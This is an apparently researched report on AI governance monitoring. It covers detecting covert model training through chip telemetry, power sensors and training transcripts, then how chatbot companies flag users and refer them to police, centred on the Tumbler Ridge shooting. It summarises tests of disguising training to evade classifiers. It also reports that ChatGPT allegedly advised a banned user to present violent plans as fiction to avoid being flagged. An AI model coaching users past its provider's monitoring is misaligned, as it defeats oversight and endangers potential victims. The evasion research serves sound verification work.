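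Nvidia chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings reveal training. They ran 162 workloads, including ordinary training, chatbots, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine chip models and took nine readings per second from each chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads.

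Even with those low error rates, most of the classifier's alarms could be false, because most jobs at a typical provider are not training runs. If a provider hosts 10,000 jobs and 100 of them involve training, the classifier would find 99 of those but also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. This is a good reason to begin with the hardware list, as Heim and colleagues suggest, and run the classifier only on the largest reservations.

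Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier with 20 families of disguised training. The classifier caught every case when the type of disguise was in its training data. For types that were not, it caught between 43% and 87% of the hardest cases, which were designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because any run large enough to interest a regulator uses thousands of chips.

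Training also uses energy, which is difficult to hide. It takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and each operation uses energy. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period, but only by training more slowly.

These readings come from software on the machine. A provider monitoring a tenant can trust them because it controls that software. An inspector monitoring a data centre's owner can trust them only if the chip protects them from tampering and signs them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such protection does not yet exist.

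### Measuring power from outside

An inspector can monitor a chip without relying on the owner's software by attaching a sensor to the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

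The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power draw when the software updates the model's weights, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data instead of calculating. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99% of three types it had not seen before, but only 48% to 88% of a fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised the rate for the fourth type to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.

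A classifier like this has to learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that instead learns what the declared jobs look like. The owner declares which jobs the chip will run, and the inspector records the chip's current during those jobs. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. In the experiment, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

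The false-alarm figure is less certain than it looks, because the chip was in use for only about half an hour of that time. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore most of these, since a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

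The monitor can also fail without any outward sign. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm level included idle time, but those used to define normal work did not. The monitor then raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor reacts. An alarm shows that the chip did something undeclared, but not that it trained a model, so it is only a reason to investigate, as in nuclear inspections.

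A classifier may also be unreliable under new conditions. When Kimpson applied a classifier published by Gargiulo and Kulp to these recordings, it flagged all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip. But it also classified every recording of a model reading a prompt, which is ordinary inference, as training.

### How much computing does a kilowatt-hour buy?

Power is a poor guide to the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an Nvidia A100, an older chip, and found that one 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mostly depending on the numbers involved. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so, before any allowance for cooling and idle power, it could pay for:

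3.6 million ÷ 2.19 trillionths ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

3.6 million ÷ 1.10 trillionths ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

The meter reading is the same in both cases. If the inspector does not know the number format either, the range widens to a factor of about 25.

Kimpson and colleagues used such measurements to calculate how much hidden work a power meter might not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper limit that may not be achievable, but a schedule they constructed hid at least 41%.

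The limit fell sharply, to 5.9%, when the inspector could rerun the declared work and had other information about how the chip was operating. But if the same share applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the meter could still miss enough work to reach the EU threshold in about 20 days. Power readings are therefore more useful for recognising training than for proving that a company stayed below a compute threshold.

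### Satellites and the grid

Inspectors can also look for whole sites from a distance. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and that electricity companies already meter large buildings. Both methods may lead inspectors to such a site, but they reveal little about what its computers are doing, because climate models, molecular simulations and financial modelling also use a great deal of power for long periods.

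*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but could not tell it apart from other industrial and computing loads of the same size. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so a site could train a model above the threshold without looking unusual on the grid.

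The survey recommends combining satellite images with power data, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But getting power data requires the electricity company's cooperation, and the data may not cover sites that generate their own power. Traffic between chips would identify training, but it stays on the site's internal network, where an outside observer cannot see it.

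In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. The experiments on single chips have since provided some figures. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the power draw of whole data centres. Its detector found training hidden among declared inference, but only in simulated data.

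### Checking a training record

A developer that wants to prove what it trained can offer much better evidence than a power reading. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system based on "training transcripts", which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list among the main ways to measure training. It would work roughly as follows:

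1. During training, software built into the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, or a short code computed from them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the settings and its own copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. An inspector takes a snapshot from a chip and asks the developer which declared run produced it.
4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of that run, starting from the previous copy of the weights, and checks whether the result matches the snapshot.

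A snapshot that matches no declared run would be strong evidence of an undeclared one. The chip has to save the snapshots itself, because a developer that hid a run would not keep an honest record of it.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. If a developer divides a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations into 1,000 stretches, a cluster of 758 H100s at 40% of peak speed could repeat one stretch in about 33 hours. By the sampling formula used for chip inspections, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a false stretch if 5% of them are false. Those checks would repeat about 6% of the run, which is expensive but much cheaper than training the model again. Two honest runs may differ slightly because chips do not always round numbers in the same order, so the inspector has to accept a close match.

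The most serious objection is confidentiality. To repeat part of a run, the inspector needs the developer's data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Developers would be especially reluctant to share them with a foreign government.

### Limiting what the inspector learns

*Confidential computing*, which some cloud companies already sell to keep customers' data private, could reduce this problem. It runs code and processes data inside a protected part of the chip. Nvidia's H100 and some Intel and AMD processors have this feature.

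The same feature could help an inspector if the chip also provides *attestation*, the signed statement that location checks use to identify a chip. Here the statement would confirm which program the chip had loaded. The developer and the inspector could agree on a program that counts operations or checks which dataset the developer used. The program would run in the protected area, and the inspector would receive only the answer and the chip's signature. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could eventually prove such details this way.

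An attestation covers only the chip that signs it. A company could prove that 9,000 of its chips did exactly what it declared, and the inspector would know nothing about another 1,000 in a different building. To rule out an undeclared run, the inspector also needs a reliable list of the company's chips, which requires registers and location checks that governments have barely begun to build.

A meter inside the chip is another possibility. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Ansari describes a proposal to add up to 10,000 small security circuits to each chip. Each circuit would have under 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about half a percent of an H100. The circuits would fit, but nobody has built a working prototype.

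### Which methods are ready?

Ansari rates hardware methods on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods exist at least as working prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no fundamental research. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" methods are ideas with no clear way to build them. The first four ratings below are Ansari's, and the last three come from applying the same scale to the evidence above.

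| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and reservation records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Workload classification | Usable now with cooperative customers; near-term against disguised work | False alarms and unfamiliar disguises |
| Power monitoring of whole sites | Usable now for finding large loads; near-term for identifying AI | Other computing looks similar |
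| Compute meter inside the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Attestation of a training run | Chip feature on sale; use by inspectors needs development | Covers only the chips that take part |
| Weight snapshots saved by the chip | Requires R&D | No tamper-proof software to save them |
| Tamper-proof record of every run on every chip | Speculative | Needs several of the other methods to work everywhere at once |

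Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari published their tests two months later, and the results justify some optimism about providers monitoring their tenants. They justify less optimism about treaties between rival states, where the party under suspicion would own the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter and another four years to deploy it widely enough, so inspectors would have to wait roughly five and a half to eight years even if the companies started now.

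### Work at several sites

Splitting a training run among several sites or providers weakens each of these signals. Honest developers also split runs, because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest clusters, so an inspector cannot treat splitting as suspicious in itself. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

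Kryś and colleagues expect such runs to be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information, as Egan and Heim had proposed. Each provider would also have to classify its jobs correctly, because if one records its part of a run as inference, the combined compute total will be too low. Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to keep up with the new training methods.

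### Why inference is harder to monitor

The "inference gain" that Goemans and colleagues describe gives regulators a reason to watch inference as well as training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it makes many attempts at each problem.

Detecting inference is not very useful on its own. Data centres everywhere run trained models for ordinary customers, and workload records do not show whether a customer is using a model to cause harm.

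A provider can still estimate the size of a deployment. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, by the usual rule of two operations per parameter. If the provider measures 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the model is handling roughly a million tokens per second. This estimate could reveal an unexpectedly large service, but not what its users are asking for.

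Inference is also harder to detect than training. The three dozen H100s that run one copy of a large model draw about 46 kilowatts, far too little to stand out on the grid. Smaller models can run on a personal computer, where no provider keeps records.

Customer checks are also harder for inference than for training. A provider looking for large training runs deals with a few big customers, each of which reserves chips for weeks. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of which come from other programs. Different parties may train the model, offer it to the public and use it, and each may know only part of what is going on.

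Ansari found that 15 of 20 methods for governing inference already rely on technology in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state that operated the model itself and wanted to hide its activity. Many of the methods also intrude on privacy more than training checks do. An inspector can learn a good deal about a training run from chip-hours and power readings, but usually has to examine the conversation to find out what someone is using a chatbot for.

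## How do AI companies watch their users, and when do they report them?

A company that runs a chatbot can read its users' conversations. If one is worrying, the company can refuse to answer, close the account or make a *referral*, which means passing the user's details or conversations to the police or another authority. Closing an account or making a referral works better if the company has some idea who the user is.

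### Who is the user?

An ordinary chatbot account requires little identification. The company typically has an email address or telephone number, the user's IP address and, for a paid account, a payment card. These details link messages to an account but don't prove who typed them. The company may even be guessing the user's age. OpenAI infers from signals in a user's behaviour whether to apply its rules for under-18s, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

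Businesses that build products on a model face stricter checks, since their software can send far more requests than a person can type. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking such organisations for a government identity document from a supported country before giving them access to some of its most advanced models. The document identifies someone who acts for the organisation but reveals little about who owns it. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stopped serving customers more than 50% owned by companies based in places where it does not offer its services, such as China, wherever those customers operate.

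Companies can also use identity checks to decide which capabilities a user gets. A request to find a flaw in software can look the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains the software or from someone who wants to break in. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work that the normal safeguards might block. Verification gives the company someone to hold responsible, which probably deters people who need to stay anonymous, but it doesn't prove that a user has good intentions.

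Anthropic reported a large failure of such checks in the same month. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic had not permitted it. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so many of them may have looked ordinary individually. Anthropic linked some of them through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, but they suggest that a ban by country mainly stops customers who obey it.

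### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to a worrying conversation. Suppose that a user writes over several evenings about attacking former colleagues:

1. Automated systems scan the messages. They include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and *hash-matching*, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files.
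2. If a system flags the account, a trained employee reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a breach of the rules or sends it on for closer review. A serious breach leads to a ban, and OpenAI then tries to close the user's other accounts and block new ones.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
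5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most cases end with a ban, because a user can break OpenAI's rules on violence and still fall far short of its threshold for a referral. That threshold covers only harm to others. When a user talks about suicide, OpenAI offers crisis resources and encourages them to seek help. If the user is a teenager whose account is linked to their parents', OpenAI may also notify the parents.

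OpenAI uses milder sanctions for some other breaches. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes the steps OpenAI announced in November 2026 for users who seek sexual material involving children. ChatGPT removes the conversation, displays a warning and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the police. OpenAI also said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself if a user kept returning to the idea of hurting someone.

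Under OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, a banned user can appeal, and the company reverses its action if the appeal succeeds. This is a reasonable remedy for a wrongful ban, but it does little for a user wrongly referred to the police, who still have the conversation after the account is restored.

Anthropic follows a similar sequence but has not published a threshold for calling the police, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do with a conversation, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of the threshold.

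### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account without telling anyone outside the company.

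Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising returning banned users, but it found this account only after the police had released her name. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, admitted this in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18 by then, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

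Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites Mother Jones's reporting on the shooter's two accounts. OpenAI had reportedly banned the first for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to present her scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged. If that is accurate, ChatGPT told a banned user how to get past OpenAI's monitoring.

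### Was the threshold wrong?

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to The Next Web (2026), some of the people who read the messages disagreed and saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is close to the wording of the threshold. So the dispute inside the company was apparently more about whether this user met the threshold than about what the threshold should be.

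The requirement that a threat be imminent is still a problem. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so a strict reading of "imminent" would have excluded it even if every reviewer had found the threat credible. The requirement suits an emergency call, where officers have to decide whether to break down a door that night, but is less suitable for deciding whether someone should make enquiries over the following weeks.

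Companies also struggle to judge whether a threat is credible, because they see only the conversation. According to Financial Express, police in Tumbler Ridge had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew this, and the police did not know about the chats. Each had information that would have made the other's more alarming. This is a good reason to refer some doubtful cases to the police. However, Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, rightly warns against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack.

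OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to find an imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the threshold for automated flags.

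O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, which would put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, but she does not mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold could do this with fairly little work, because its reviewers have already identified those accounts.

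### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed the first seven American lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised to the town a few days earlier. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September.

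By November there were 41 lawsuits. In a motion filed on 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all of them, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. The free-speech argument seems to fit complaints about ChatGPT's answers better than complaints that OpenAI did not warn the police, because a company can be required to report a threat without any restriction on what its chatbot says.

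Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the duty that California places on psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

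That reply is strong on the wording of the law but does not address the reason for the duty, which is that the therapist has a special relationship with the patient and can foresee the harm. OpenAI's employees had read the messages, and some of them foresaw the harm. But a therapist has met the patient, knows the history and is professionally trained to judge danger. Extending the duty to chatbots would place it on a company that has hundreds of millions of users and none of these advantages.

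The litigation may also let outsiders examine the decision for the first time. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and ordered the parties to file most of the material publicly on 8 December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the parties may remove practical instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy.

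British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

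### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI employees met to review about ten difficult cases and agree on criteria for referring users to the police. The company then typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint, which relays a second Wall Street Journal investigation. Investigators wanted to call the police far more often. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, wanted more privacy for users and warned that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

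Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a boy in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school, although he had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. As far as the employees know, he has not hurt anyone. His case looks at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, so OpenAI can learn little from the outcomes about where to set the threshold for reporting.

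On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in a post that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of over 800, or between 27 and 53 times the earlier figure. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure comes from anonymous sources and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case. Looser criteria probably explain much of the increase. More users and better detection may also have contributed, but OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters.

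Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post also leaves out which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, and how many led to an arrest. OpenAI claims that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence.

One of them concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, which puts his arrest around 20 June. The third quarter began on 1 July, so the referral was probably not one of the 200.

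The other report is about cyberstalking in Florida. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of policy on strategic risks, gave evidence to the Southport Inquiry, a British investigation set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, the 200 referrals were specifically about credible and imminent attack planning. Cyberstalking does not obviously fit that category, so either the category is broader than it sounds or OpenAI chose an unrepresentative example.

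Referrals are only one way in which user data reaches the authorities, and the numbers for the others are very different:

| Type of disclosure or request | Period | Number | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referrals, as the Wall Street Journal reported | Typical year, as of summer 2025 | 15 to 30 | OpenAI, by choice |
| Police referrals, as OpenAI reported | July to September 2026 | Over 200 | OpenAI, by choice |
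| Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | OpenAI, largely under a legal duty |
| Government requests for the content of conversations | January to June 2026 | 146 | A government |
| Government requests for other account data | January to June 2026 | 620 | A government |
| Emergency requests | January to June 2026 | 28 | A government |

OpenAI does not disclose data in response to every government request. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

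OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or their results. Without the results, readers can't tell whether a rise in referrals means the company has become better at finding dangerous people or more willing to report harmless ones.

### Anthropic's two referrals

Anthropic made two referrals in August and early autumn 2026 that became public. In August, a Claude user said that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by 4 September.

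About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her to the police. Deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she had been using Claude as a diary.

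Both threats named a target and mentioned a gun, so they would probably meet OpenAI's published threshold too. Brinsa objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see how it decided to report them, though he does not claim that it should have stayed silent. His objection is fair, and the first case makes it more pressing because Anthropic was both the judge of the threat and its intended victim. A company could easily take a threat against its own staff more seriously than one against a stranger.

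The cases also show that reporting a user can take days. The August user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. That is quick enough for a plan that takes months, but it would be far too slow for an attack like the one at Florida State University in April 2025. According to court records described by Newsmax, the man charged with that attack asked ChatGPT in the two hours before it how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI gave the police his ChatGPT account after the attack.

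### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for hidden training runs, because very few people plan a massacre. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 120 are really planning an attack. Its filter catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

True alarms: 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119

False alarms: (1,200,000,000 − 120) × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

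Only about one alarm in 10,100 is true, because innocent users outnumber the planners by ten million to one.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but this takes a lot of work. At five minutes each, 1.2 million alarms would take 100,000 hours to read, a week's work for 2,500 full-time employees. If the reviewers are also right 99% of the time, they would pass on about 118 planners and 12,000 innocent people, so the police would still visit roughly a hundred harmless users for every dangerous one. True and false referrals would be equal in number only if the whole process wrongly referred about one innocent user in ten million.

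The police would struggle to handle such numbers. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a YouTube executive told the Southport Inquiry the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter come to about 15 a week worldwide. To refer so few, a company has to discard nearly every flag, and these will include some flags on people who really are planning violence.

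Better classifiers reduce false alarms. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's new classifier for child sexual abuse material flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which makes each flagged image almost twice as likely to be abusive. A similar gain in the hypothetical would still leave about 5,000 false alarms for every true one. An abusive image can also be recognised from the image alone, whereas a violent message may be a threat, a joke or part of a novel.

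This arithmetic is a fair reason for companies not to report every flag, but a much weaker defence of the decision on Tumbler Ridge. By the time a dozen employees were discussing that one account, the filter and the first reviewers had already ruled out almost all the others. The chance that an account that reaches that stage belongs to a dangerous person is unknown, but it is far higher than one in 10,100.

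### Threat reports and usage statistics

Companies also publish findings from their monitoring without reporting individual users. In a *threat report*, a company describes groups that misused its models and what it did about them. OpenAI's February 2026 report described accounts it had closed for romance scams, covert influence campaigns and links to the Chinese police. One campaign tried to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

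Such reports help other companies and potential victims recognise the methods they describe. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investment scam that targeted American doctors in their forties by replying to their social media posts about golf. A bank or a social network can look for the same pattern. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so the reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

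*Aggregate usage statistics* cover ordinary users as well. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that produces them. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small to hide an individual, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group. An analyst might learn, without reading any conversations, that many people ask for help with tax forms.

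Usage statistics intrude on privacy much less than human review does. But they would not have identified Van Rootselaar, because a system that discards small groups to protect privacy also discards a lone user with an unusual plan. Regulators could still use such figures to check a company's monitoring, for instance by asking how many conversations about violence it flagged, reviewed and referred.

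### What does American law require?

American companies have no general duty to report a user who appears to be planning violence, but federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The provider does not have to search for such material. This difference helps explain why OpenAI made more than 126,000 of these reports in six months and so few referrals for violence.

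The law generally permits a company to warn the police voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain providers can disclose the content of customers' communications, but it lets them give content to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception may partly explain why companies favour the word "imminent" in their reporting thresholds.

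That act may not apply to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store messages between people, and a chatbot is a party to the conversation. Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had "not shown" that the act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than a ruling that it does not apply. If another court did rule that way, companies would no longer need the emergency exception to refer a user, and users would lose one legal protection against disclosure. Constitutional limits on how the state may use a company's searches would remain.

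A 2025 California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how often they directed users to crisis services. The reports let the state check whether the safeguard is in use, but they may not identify anyone.

### Duties in Europe and Canada

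The European Union already requires some online services to report threats. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies to *hosting services*, which store information that users provide. If such a service learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities. The duty covers likely future crimes even if they are not imminent, so it is stricter than OpenAI's threshold. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, but that does not settle whether Article 18 covers every chat.

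Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and place new duties on social media and chatbot companies (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill was still before Parliament in the autumn. On 19 October the justice minister tabled a statement on its compatibility with Canadians' constitutional rights, including free expression and protection from unreasonable searches (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

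The bill covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, even if their developers did not design them for it. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* finds that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other four parts of the definition, and that this part is the least certain. The bill would probably not cover an assistant that a company offers only to its own staff.

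Under section 51, if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure another person, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to human help. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in The Epoch Times, objects that companies could comply only by scanning a vast number of lawful conversations. That is true, but the largest companies already do so voluntarily. The bill would make scanning a legal duty and extend it to smaller services that may not scan at all.

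Automatic interruptions also have a base-rate problem. The filter in the hypothetical would interrupt 1.2 million harmless users a week, including novelists. An interruption does much less damage than a police visit, so a lower threshold is easier to justify for interrupting users than for referring them to the police.

The interruption duty alone would have changed little in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI went further than interrupting a chat by closing the first account, but it did not alert the police. The bill would also let the new commission issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Public guidance would at least give companies a common standard, but its effect would depend on where the commission set the threshold and how firmly it held companies to it.

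British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill in June although it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), considers existing offences and the bill sufficient. He expects the new duties to make such cases easier to argue in court, because plaintiffs could cite an obligation in Canadian law instead of relying on one that applies to psychotherapists in California.

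## Does it matter whether the monitor is a state or a company?

An OpenAI reviewer and a police officer may read the same conversation, but they have different powers over the person who wrote it. The reviewer can close the account without a warrant or a hearing. The officer can search the person's home and make an arrest, but may have to justify both in court. Monitors of chips and training runs differ in much the same way:

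| | State monitor | Private monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Whatever people must report, plus what it finds by inspection or court order | Its own customers' activity, often in detail and as it happens |
| What it can compel | Documents, testimony and access to buildings, with penalties for refusal | Only what the contract allows, though it can refuse service |
| Whom it answers to | Courts, legislators and voters | Owners, customers and its own regulators |
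| What it gains from finding a violation | Public credit and a reason for a larger budget | Less legal risk, but often one customer fewer |
| What it loses by missing one | Public trust | Little, unless somebody finds out |
| Rights of the monitored person | Constitutional limits and appeal to a court | Contract, privacy law and sometimes an internal appeal |

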